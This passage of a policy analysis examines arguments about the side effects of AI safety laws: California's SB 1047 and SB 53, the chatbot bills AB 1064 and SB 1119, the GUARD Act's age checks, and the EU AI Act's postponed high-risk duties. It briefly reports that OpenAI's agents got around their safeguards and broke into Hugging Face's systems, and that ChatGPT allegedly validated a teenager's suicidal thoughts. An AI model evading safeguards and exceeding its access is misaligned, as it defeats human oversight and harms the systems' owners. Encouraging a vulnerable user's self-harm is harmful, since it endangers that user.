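Incorporating outside California would have done little to help companies avoid the bill, which defined developers by what they trained, regardless of where they had their headquarters. For this reason, Wiener called the threat to leave a "tired argument", Fortune (2024) reported. Gandhi added that a company could escape the bill only by giving up all its business in California, then the world's fifth-largest economy. He also quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies Silicon Valley and expected the region to keep its advantage if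 the compliance burden was small.

Meta kept a model out of Europe while still doing business there, and a developer might have done the same in California. But many of SB 1047's duties began before training, so withholding the finished model would not have removed them. Lofgren also did not show that the European rules resembled the bill.

OpenAI's letter adds little evidence to hers. OpenAI gave no figures, named no company that planned to leave, and did not say that it would leave itself. The letter did describe another mechanism, in which states compete with federal agencies for the few people who understand these risks, and every agency has less expertise as a result. OpenAI proposed leaving the matter to the federal government, which had no binding law of this kind.

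### A false sense of security

Newsom objected that the bill covered too little. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

Newsom was right about the bill's coverage. A $5 million model trained on data about viruses would have stayed outside the bill however dangerous it was, because the agency could not lower the cost threshold. But a gap in a law does harm only if someone takes less care because the law exists, and Newsom did not say who would. Legislators might have considered the problem solved and stopped working on small models. There is some evidence against this in his veto message, where he mentioned having signed over a dozen other bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

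Newsom also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Senator Scott Wiener answered in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two complaints are compatible if the aim is to regulate AI by its use instead of its size, as Newsom apparently wanted. But such a law would have reached many of the small developers Li wanted to spare.

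Lofgren and Eshoo argued that the bill would be futile against weapons because someone in another state could publish the models that California restricted, and that federal controls on the physical tools for making weapons would work better. The first point assumes that developers elsewhere could escape the bill, which its supporters denied. The second is a good reason to control the tools, but a government can control both the tools and the models.

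### Was there anything to wait for?

Lofgren asked the legislature to "put this bill aside for further study and consideration". She argued that AI safety was a young science without standard tests, and that the bill required companies to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. Under the bill, developers only had to "consider" such guidance, and Gandhi pointed out that the federal standards institute had published some in July. Her general point still had merit, because courts would have had to decide what care was reasonable when few practices were established.

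Anthropic agreed about the science but came to a different conclusion. It had earlier offered to support the bill if legislators replaced detailed rules, enforceable before any harm occurred, with penalties that would deter carelessness. Anthropic judged that the August amendments went about halfway towards this. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He thought the field's immaturity was a reason both to let companies write their own plans and to push them to do the missing research. He expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years.

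Amodei also warned in his letter that if the first law on catastrophic risk turned out to be burdensome or illogical, people would associate the whole subject with bad rules. This is close to Hirschman's strict sense of jeopardy, in which one reform endangers another, except that the endangered reforms here are future ones. He gave this as a reason to keep the bill as lean as possible, and did not ask Newsom to veto it.

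Regulated companies have an incentive to exaggerate their costs, so Anthropic's judgment that it could bear the burden deserves more weight than a company's usual complaint. That judgment should still be discounted somewhat, because Anthropic already had a safety plan of the kind the bill required and some of its competitors did not.

Lofgren named no study and no date, so her letter gives little reason to think that a delay would have helped anyone find and remove the side effects she predicted. Newsom gave more reason, because he referred to forthcoming federal guidance and to risk analyses by state agencies, and he asked a group of experts that included Li to advise on new legislation.

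### What SB 53 left out

According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, SB 53 put that group's recommendations into law. It kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster but dropped most of the provisions that had caused the dispute.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
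| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the computing cost of training, 30 percent for a repeat, plus damages | $1 million per violation, mainly for failing to publish, report or follow the plan |

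SB 53 had no shutdown duty, so the argument about kill switches no longer applied. It also dropped the release ban and the damages, which removed most of the reason to fear for open-weight models, since publishing a safety plan is about as burdensome for an open developer as for a closed one. The revenue threshold further protected start-ups. SB 53 also addressed several of Anthropic's remaining complaints, including those about short reporting deadlines and customer checks, and Anthropic supported it.

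SB 53 did not resolve Newsom's objection that a bill covering only the largest models could create a false sense of security. It too covers only the largest models, and its main duties apply only to high-revenue companies. He signed it anyway, so either he had changed his mind or the objection had never been decisive.

Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that OpenAI still warned legislators they might be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, makes public agencies study a project's environmental effects before they approve it, and opponents can sue on the ground that the study was inadequate. In 1972 the state's supreme court extended the act to private projects that need a public permit. Many Californians now blame it for long delays in building housing.

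The comparison explains why a much milder bill did not satisfy the companies. Albergotti wrote that they saw it as the first step down a slippery slope, so they were objecting to what the law might become. Pointing to the current text cannot refute that forecast, since CEQA's original text also looked modest. But SB 53 mostly lacks CEQA's mechanism. Developers do not need the state's approval to release a model, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. The neighbours, competitors and campaigners who bring lawsuits under CEQA have no such right under SB 53. A later legislature could give them one, and that would be the time to make this objection.

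Albergotti also quoted a criticism published by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry trade group, that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". SB 1047 had attached its largest penalties to tangible harm, and opponents had attacked it for that. These objections came from different critics, so they don't show that anyone was inconsistent, but they do suggest that no choice of penalty would have satisfied all of them.

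### The record since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Official evidence about compliance will come slowly, because the state's first yearly summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027. The law has also been in effect for only nine months, which is too short to test the comparison with CEQA, whose costs built up over decades.

The fear that companies would leave or stop releasing models can be checked a little sooner. OpenAI, which had warned about both, unveiled its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. A very burdensome law might have changed developers' behaviour by then. But this is weak evidence, because one company's release doesn't show whether other companies delayed theirs or whether founders started companies elsewhere.

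According to the same press release, OpenAI's agents got around their safeguards in the summer of 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 was in force at the time but did not prevent the attack. It requires companies to plan, disclose and report, so it can reduce such risks only indirectly, by giving companies a reason to write better plans and follow them. Wiener and the legislators who wrote similar laws in New York and Illinois responded by asking the leading companies for an independently verified agreement to slow down.

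A company that faces a penalty for breaking its own safety plan has a reason to promise less. Researchers could look for this possible side effect by comparing public plans from before and after January 2026 to see whether they have become vaguer, although companies also revise them for other reasons.

None of this can show whether Lofgren and Li were right about SB 1047. They predicted that liability and a shutdown duty would drive developers away from open-weight models, and SB 53 contains neither. If companies continue to publish such models, that is not evidence for either side, because both would have expected it under a law that only requires disclosure. The veto may have prevented the harm they predicted, or SB 1047 might not have caused it.

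### Rejecting an imperfect bill

The law professor Peter Salib criticised this way of opposing safety laws in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush* (2025), while New York was considering its own bill, the RAISE Act. He was responding to three commentators, Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who accepted that AI could cause disasters but opposed the bills meant to prevent them. By his account, they complained of vague terms, underfunded enforcement agencies and heavier burdens on small firms. Salib did not call these criticisms wrong, but replied that they apply to practically any law and so cannot be used to distinguish a bad bill from a good one.

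Salib mainly argued that opponents should reject a bill in favour of a better one only if they can describe the better one and have reason to think a legislature will pass it. He thought the average AI bill was much worse than RAISE or SB 1047, and that Congress would not pass a safety law soon.

Suppose a flawed law would do 8 units of net good a year for ten years, and an ideal law would do 10 a year but take a year longer to pass. Over those ten years, the flawed law would do 80 units of good and the ideal one 90. If the only other outcome is no law at all, rejecting the flawed law makes sense only if the ideal one has a better than 89 percent chance of passing. If the flawed law would do only 3 units a year, that threshold falls to 33 percent. If it would do more harm than good, opponents should reject it even if no better law could pass.

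The disagreement is therefore partly about how bad the bill is, which Salib's argument cannot settle. Ball and Rozenshtein also worried that one state's attitude to risk might not represent the country's, and they wanted federal law to displace state laws. Salib answered that a single state law creates no conflict with others, and that Congress could still override state laws later if they clashed. Amodei's worry about bad first laws would be another reason to wait for a better one, though he did not make that argument.

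Later events partly support each side. California still got a frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect only a year after SB 1047 would have. Congress did not pass the federal law that Lofgren preferred in that time. She had said in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". By June 2025, a new administration had revoked the previous president's order on AI, and Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws. Whether SB 53 is the better law that opponents had asked for or the weaker one that supporters had feared depends on how much one values the liability and shutdown rules.

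### Audits return

Within a year, lawmakers returned to outside audits, which SB 53 had left out. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. California passed two audit laws that same year. Both began as proposals in 2025, AB 1405 to register AI auditors and regulate their conduct, and SB 813 to have private bodies certify AI systems under state supervision.

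OpenAI could reasonably cite these laws as the next steps on the slope it had described. But legislators passed them openly, as new bills that companies could oppose, whereas much of CEQA's growth came through the courts. Adding laws in sequence may also have some merit. Frazier had objected to RAISE because there might be too few independent auditors to check compliance, and a state can help address that by setting standards for auditors.

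The length of the delay varies by provision. SB 1047 would have required safety plans from January 2025, so the veto postponed that duty by one year, or T = 1 in the formula for the loss from waiting. Its audits would have begun in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. SB 53 set no later date for the shutdown duty or the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, so the request for further study has so far had the effect of rejecting both.

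## Chatbots for children: the fear of a total ban and the risks of age checks

A companion chatbot can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. In October 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a California bill to keep dangerous companion chatbots away from minors. He again endorsed the aim, but wrote that the bill's restrictions were so broad that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) reprints his message along with the arguments for and against the bill.

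Much of the bill's support had come from two lawsuits in which parents blamed chatbots for their sons' suicides. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, had formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot character he created. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, allege that OpenAI's ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. Common Sense Media, the child-advocacy group that sponsored the bill, and its allies said that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions by May 2025 and that over half used them regularly.

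### Could any chatbot have passed the test?

AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) reproduces the final text. A company could not offer a companion chatbot to a minor unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of these:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
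- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- sexually explicit conversation
- putting validation of the user's beliefs above factual accuracy or the child's safety
- pursuing engagement at the expense of the safeguards against the other five

The attorney general could seek $25,000 per violation, and a child who suffered actual harm could sue for damages, including punitive damages.

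Under the bill, a chatbot's legality depended on what it could do, regardless of how rarely it did it or how hard the company had tried to prevent it. A language model usually picks its words partly at random from a range of likely ones, so its developer can make a harmful answer rare but cannot show that the model will never give one. If tests find that a chatbot encourages disordered eating in one conversation in a million, and Californian teenagers have a million conversations with it a day, the company can foresee about one such case a day. More thorough testing would increase the company's legal risk, because it would make more failures foreseeable. A court might have excused failures that good precautions had made very unlikely, but the bill's text contained no such exception.

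The clause on factual accuracy was more poorly drafted. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who wants to know whether Santa Claus is real. An answer that protects the child's belief puts that belief above factual accuracy, so the bill would have treated the answer like encouragement of self-harm. The coalition's other example, a child who asks whether a sick parent will die, is weaker, because a chatbot can gently suggest talking to an adult without validating any false belief.

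Newsom was therefore right that hardly any general chatbot could have passed the test. But the test applied only to companion chatbots, which the bill defined as those that retain information from earlier interactions to personalise later ones, ask emotional questions that the user has not prompted, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that lacked any one of these features was outside the bill. A company cannot guarantee what a model will say, but it can switch off the model's memory of past conversations. On the most natural reading of the bill, it could then have kept offering a general chatbot to minors. Pupils would have lost, for example, a tutor that remembers which algebra problems they got wrong, but they would have lost far less than under a total ban.

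The Senate had added this definition on 5 September 2025. The earlier text regulated a wider class of "covered products". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, these included companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause a "harmful ongoing emotional attachment", which would have been even harder to rule out. The California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) records that the changes also removed limits on training AI with children's data. The amendments reduced the number of products at risk but kept the capability test for the rest.

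CCIA's coalition still warned that students would lose customised tutors and translation tools. A translation tool does not normally ask its users how they feel, so the warning about translation tools did not fit the amended bill. In *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025), CCIA also claimed that the bill covered models "not designed to be a chatbot".

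Newsom's forecast could still have come true if companies had found it cheaper to exclude minors than to build them a version without memory. Character.AI, the service Setzer used, provides some evidence that companies will exclude minors. In late October 2025 it announced that it would stop offering open-ended chats to users under 18, although no law required it to. But its main product was companionship, and it was already facing lawsuits over that product. The maker of a general assistant could have complied more easily, and would have had more teenage customers to lose because teenagers use general assistants for things like homework.

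### The sponsors' reply and the lobbying

Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember who wrote the bill, replied that it would have "still allowed for educational tools" (Axios, *California's next AI chatbots fight*). The bill's text did allow such tools, provided that companies removed one of the three companion features from them. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also supported the bill (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*).

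According to spending records reviewed in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025), four industry groups reported spending about half a million dollars on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, on AB 1064 and other bills. Common Sense Media reported over $94,000. One of the industry groups, the American Innovators Network, had also run more than two dozen advertisements against AB 1064, claiming that it would "hurt classrooms".

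After the veto, Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". The published lobbying figures were lower, but they left out the third quarter, when lobbying was probably heaviest. They also show that the warning about classrooms came from groups that would probably have opposed the bill whether or not the warning was true. Their testimony is therefore very weak evidence that it was true, and the wording of the bill is better evidence.

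Supporters of strict rules also argued from unintended consequences. Newsom was also considering SB 243, a milder bill by State Senator Steve Padilla that some industry groups had come to prefer. Common Sense Media and other child-safety groups withdrew their support after amendments removed outside audits from the bill. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics warned that the weakened bill could "mislead parents and users into believing they are safeguarded when they are not". Newsom had made a similar argument about false security against SB 1047, but he signed SB 243.

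### What Adam's Law changed

In his veto message, Newsom promised to work with the legislature on a new bill the following year. This gave the delay a purpose and an approximate date, unlike Lofgren's request for further study of SB 1047. Supporters of AB 1064 also pursued a ballot measure, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. The measure probably gave the bill's opponents a reason to compromise.

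The result was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. Padilla wrote it with Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. The Senate gave it final approval 39 to 0, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. OpenAI and Pinterest announced their support that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains the full text.

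| | AB 1064 (vetoed 2025) | SB 1119 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Offer minors no companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of the listed harms | Assess risks before release, mitigate them, and take "reasonable measures" against 14 kinds of conduct |
| Outside audit | None | First by January 2029, then every two years; operators with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032 |
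| Crisis protocol | None | Refer the child to a crisis service; if the threat is imminent, alert a linked parent or connect the child to a helpline |
| Default time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours per day |
| Parental controls | None | Parents can change the defaults and block access for children under 16 |
| Memory of past conversations | Part of the definition of a companion | Off by default, with some exceptions from age 16 |
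| Maximum civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |

SB 1119 probably covers more chatbots than AB 1064 would have. It uses SB 243's definition, which the National Law Review summarises as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship. A chatbot can fit that description without asking unprompted emotional questions. The bill's list of forbidden conduct is also longer and includes expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

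The "reasonable measures" standard removed most of the danger of a ban. A company that tests its chatbot and takes sensible precautions can comply even if the chatbot sometimes fails. The redesign addressed the side effect Newsom had warned about, but it also excused some harmful conversations that AB 1064 would have punished. It did not depend on any discovery made in 2026. SB 243 already required "reasonable measures" against sexual content, and the legislature could have used the same wording in AB 1064 before sending it to Newsom.

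Industry groups also objected to SB 1119. According to a California Assembly analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce found an earlier version too burdensome, and the American Innovators Network expected disproportionate costs for start-ups. OpenAI's support is evidence that a large company can afford to comply, but it is little evidence that small ones can. Some may exclude minors, which the law permits if they publicly describe how they determine users' ages.

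### Eighteen months of weaker protection

AB 1064 would have taken effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's Department of Justice had budgeted to enforce it from that date. SB 1119's main duties start on 1 July 2027, so the veto postponed stronger protection by 18 months.

SB 243 gave children some protection in the meantime. It has been in force since January 2026, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. Companies must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and referring users in distress to crisis services. For users they know to be minors, they must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial, give a reminder every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit material, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. Critics complained that a company could avoid these extra duties by not finding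 out who was a minor, but AB 1064 would have had the same weakness until 2027.

SB 1119 appears to create a gap in protections for minors. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, it repeals SB 243's duties towards known minors, but most of the replacement duties start six months later. On a plain reading, the companion chatbot law will not require break reminders or measures against sexual content for minors during those six months, although the suicide protocol will still apply to users of all ages. If this was an oversight, legislators can fix it with an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote.

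It is hard to establish how much harm the veto caused. Setzer and Raine died before either bill could have taken effect, so their deaths show what was at stake but not what happened during the delay. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over alleged harm to children, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). Even if their allegations are true, AB 1064 might not have prevented the harm. To estimate the harm caused by waiting, researchers would need to know how many minors chatbots harmed after January 2026, how many of them the companies knew were minors, and what the companies would have changed because of AB 1064.

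The break-even formula can be applied to Newsom's veto by assuming, in his favour, that the delay was certain to remove the side effect. Repair would have taken about a year, since the legislature rewrote SB 243 within a year of its signing. Waiting 18 months was then better only if p × C exceeded 1.5 × L, where p is the chance of a total ban, C is the harm a year of it would have done to minors, and L is the yearly harm that AB 1064 would have prevented beyond what SB 243 already prevented. If the chance of a ban was 50 percent, C had to be more than three times L. Someone who thinks AB 1064 would have prevented several deaths will doubt that a ban could do that much harm. But if companies would have treated AB 1064 much like SB 243 until 2027, L was small and the veto is easier to defend.

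New York will soon provide better evidence about the forecast. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that forbids 12 kinds of chatbot features for minors from January 2027. It applies to prohibited output "at any point during" an interaction, according to The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, which makes it nearly as strict as AB 1064. It also prohibits "flattery" but doesn't define it. Tech:NYC, an industry group, responded that safety "should not mean cutting them off from tools that help them learn", according to Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026). If companies withdraw general assistants from minors in New York but keep them in California, Newsom's fear will look more reasonable, though the comparison will be imperfect because the two states' laws differ in other ways.

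### The GUARD Act and identity documents

In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 to ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18, which is part of what Newsom feared AB 1064 would do unintentionally. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* describes a broad version of the bill under which users of any AI chatbot would need an account and proof of age. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners proved their age, and could not rely on a typed-in birth date alone.

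The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026, after limiting the age checks to companion chatbots. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported that companies could check ages using a government ID or information that a bank, device operating system or app store already held. Senator Alex Padilla of California voted for the bill but had "questions and concerns" about data security. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, opposed it, partly because of the risks of collecting identity documents on a large scale.

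The full Senate had not scheduled a vote when the committee approved the bill. In August, a Senate committee advanced four other child-safety proposals that conflicted with a package the House had already passed, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In late October, the Associated Press described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI", so the GUARD Act had evidently not become law by then. Unless Congress passes it before the new members take office in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both houses.

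The privacy objection is that a company has to check adults too in order to find out which users are children. If it uses identity documents for this, thieves can steal the copies. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had breached a customer-support contractor and may have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users. Many of them had sent the documents to appeal a decision about their age.

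The other harm is the loss of anonymity. An adult with an abusive partner or an embarrassing illness may not ask a chatbot for advice if its operator has a copy of their passport. This can happen even if nobody steals the copy, and it is harder to measure than a breach because nobody records the questions people decide not to ask.

Lawmakers can reduce both harms without giving up age checks. A chatbot company needs to know only whether a user is an adult, not the user's name. The version of the GUARD Act that Biometric Update describes would limit what companies collect, require encryption and forbid them to sell the data. But it would let them keep the data for as long as "reasonably necessary". Requiring them to delete each document immediately after the check would be safer. Using information that an app store already holds would avoid making another copy, though the store might then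 learn which chatbots its customers use.

### Evasion

Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification and bans have not worked on social media and that legislators are wrong to copy them for chatbots. Ambrose prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls. This is mainly a claim that age checks and bans are futile rather than harmful, since a child who gets around a check is usually no worse off than before, unless the child moves to a more dangerous service.

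The United Kingdom began requiring age checks for pornography and some other harmful material on 25 July 2025, under its Online Safety Act. Within hours, the company Proton reported that British sign-ups for its virtual private network, which can make users appear to be in another country, had risen by more than 1,400 percent. This is good evidence that many people wanted to avoid the checks, but it is unclear how many of them were children, because adults who did not want to show a document had the same reason to sign up. The Los Angeles Times reported that teenagers in Australia were also finding ways around that country's ban on social media for children under 16.

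The objection that age checks are futile partly conflicts with the objection that they threaten privacy, because people who evade a check do not hand over their documents. Both can still be right if determined teenagers evade the check and law-abiding adults comply. The check would then protect few children while putting many adults' privacy at risk. Parental controls can also be evaded, because a child can open a second account without a parent knowing.

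### Treating every user as a child

SB 1119 lets companies either establish a user's age or give all users most of the protections meant for children, without checking anyone's age. Companies that establish age first use the age signals that another California law, AB 1043, requires operating systems and app stores to provide. These signals rely on an age that someone enters when setting up a device, so they expose fewer documents than an ID check but are easier to falsify.

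The second option removes the privacy problem for people who accept the limits. An adult can use the chatbot anonymously, and a child has no age check to evade. But every user gets a chatbot that remembers nothing from past conversations by default and stops after two hours a day. The company may lift these limits only if it has "actual knowledge" that the user is an adult, so adults who want the full product will probably still have to prove their age.

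The option suits a homework helper or a general assistant that people use briefly. It is much less attractive to a company that sells adults long, personal conversations with a chatbot, the kind of product that worries legislators most. Congress also could not simply copy the option into the GUARD Act. That bill bans minors from companion chatbots, so a company that treated every user as a child would have to bar everyone from them.

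## The European Union's postponed duties for high-risk AI

California's legislators dealt with the predicted ban on children's chatbots by rewriting the bill. The European Union instead postponed the strict duties for "high-risk" systems in its AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. In July 2026, days before most of those duties were due to start, it moved them back by 12 to 16 months.

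Some advocates of postponement argued that companies would waste money trying to comply before the technical standards were finished. Others argued more broadly that the Act would drive investment and products out of Europe. The first claim is much easier to check, because it is clear whether a standard exists. It is also the better argument for a delay, because the standards will eventually be finished, whereas a law that would drive out investment in 2026 would presumably still do so in 2028.

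### What the Act requires

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI that can be high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, insurance pricing, education, policing and migration. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, toy or lift (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

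The provider of such a system must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works, allow for human oversight, and make it accurate, robust and secure. The provider must also run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. Organisations that use such systems also have duties. An employer, for example, must inform workers before using one on them.

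The Act states many of these requirements in general terms. For example, it calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure for a tool that ranks job applicants. Technical standards supply such details. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the authorities presume that a company that follows one meets the corresponding requirement. A company may comply in some other way, but then it has to show that its method is good enough.

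### The campaign to stop the clock

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years so that companies could prepare and legislators could simplify the rules. That September Mario Draghi, who wrote the EU's 2024 report on competitiveness, called for a pause in the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were clearer, although some drawbacks appear only once a rule applies.

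*Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommended postponing the duties by at least 12 months because an organisation needs 6 to 12 months to put a single technical standard into practice. The standards bodies were planning about 35 standards and would finish most of them only in late 2025 or early 2026.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that included a postponement. The European Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

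| | Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | Annex I products, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Original start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| New start | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Delay | 16 months | 12 months |

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have started. Until then, careful companies had to prepare for the August deadline, so some had presumably already done much of the work the delay was supposed to spare them.

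### How late the standards were

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, 18 months after the original deadline.

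Companies were right that the standards were delayed. The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the standards' complexity, a tight timetable, limited resources and the need for agreement within an unusually large and diverse committee. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) took the exceptional step of speeding up the standard-setting process. If a draft did well in public consultation, they would skip the final vote and leave any remaining comments for the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee warned of "serious unintended consequences". Hurried standards could hurt companies, as could a lack of standards, since a company that adopts the first version may soon have to adapt to a second.

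In the break-even formula, the probability of the side effect, p, was close to 100 percent, because it was clear well before August 2026 that most standards would not be ready. The wasted work would have continued until the standards arrived. If that takes about as long as the delay, R and T cancel out. Waiting is then better if the chance that the standards will be ready by the new date (q) times the yearly cost of complying without them (C) is greater than the yearly harm that the duties would prevent (L).

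The European Commission did not make this comparison. It carried out no new impact assessment because it saw no policy options it could "meaningfully" test. It expected the whole Omnibus, including the postponement, to save about €297 million to €433 million. It also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the amendments would not alter which systems the Act covered or what it required of them. That reasoning implies that waiting does no harm, but a duty protects nobody before it starts. Even if all the savings came from the postponement, they would come to at most about one euro for each of the EU's 440 million consumers. The harm to wrongly rejected job applicants and borrowers would not have to be very large to outweigh that.

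The EU could have dealt with the missing standards more narrowly. It applied duties to developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, from August 2025 but gave the Commission no power to fine them until August 2026. It could have offered providers of high-risk systems a similar period without fines, or postponed only the duties that depend on standards. An employer needs no technical standard to tell workers that software is evaluating them, but the Omnibus postponed that duty with the rest.

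Another reason the Omnibus gives for the delay is that member states were late in setting up the authorities to enforce the Act. This makes the blanket postponement easier to defend, because starting on time would have prevented less harm where nobody was ready to enforce the duties.

### The estimate of 31 billion euros

The argument about investment predates the Act. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Benjamin Mueller estimated the costs of the Commission's 2021 draft. He worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the pro-industry American think tank ITIF. He put compliance costs at €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. Compliance for one high-risk product, he estimated, could cost a small business up to €400,000, or about 40 percent of its profits.

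The €31 billion is what companies would spend on compliance, a burden that legislators foresaw. Lost investment in start-ups and the emigration of entrepreneurs would be side effects, but ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) explicitly excludes both from its analysis, so the figure doesn't measure an exodus, although people cite it as proof of one.

Mueller's figure is also too high as an estimate of compliance costs. He took his data from a study that the research institute CEPS had conducted for the Commission with two consultancies. The study estimated that compliance would add 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk system if its maker did not yet meet any of the requirements. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) objected that Mueller had apparently applied the 17 percent to all AI investment, although the study had assumed that only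 10 percent of systems would be high-risk. It also objected that he had ignored the work companies already do in the normal course of business, such as checking that their products are accurate.

Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10 percent was arbitrary and that up to 35 percent of the European economy was exposed. CEPS accepted that others could reasonably challenge its assumption. But Mueller's own figure would not rescue his estimate, as scaling the €31 billion by different shares shows:

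| Share of AI investment that is high-risk | Compliance cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 100 percent, as in the original estimate | €31 billion |
| 35 percent, Mueller's share of the economy | €10.9 billion |
| 15 percent, the top of the Commission's range | €4.7 billion |
| 10 percent, CEPS's assumption | €3.1 billion |

Even 35 percent is probably too high, because the Act covers particular uses of AI rather than whole sectors. In education, for example, the draft covered systems that assess students or determine who gets a place, but not every program a school uses.

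Mueller also replied that the law was unnecessary if companies already did most of the work. But a law that adds little work for careful companies can still be needed for careless ones.

His investment forecast has even less support. Tech Monitor reported the predicted fall as €10.9 billion, the same as his estimate of yearly compliance costs. He seems to have assumed that each euro spent on compliance would reduce AI investment by a euro, which is not evidence of how investors would behave.

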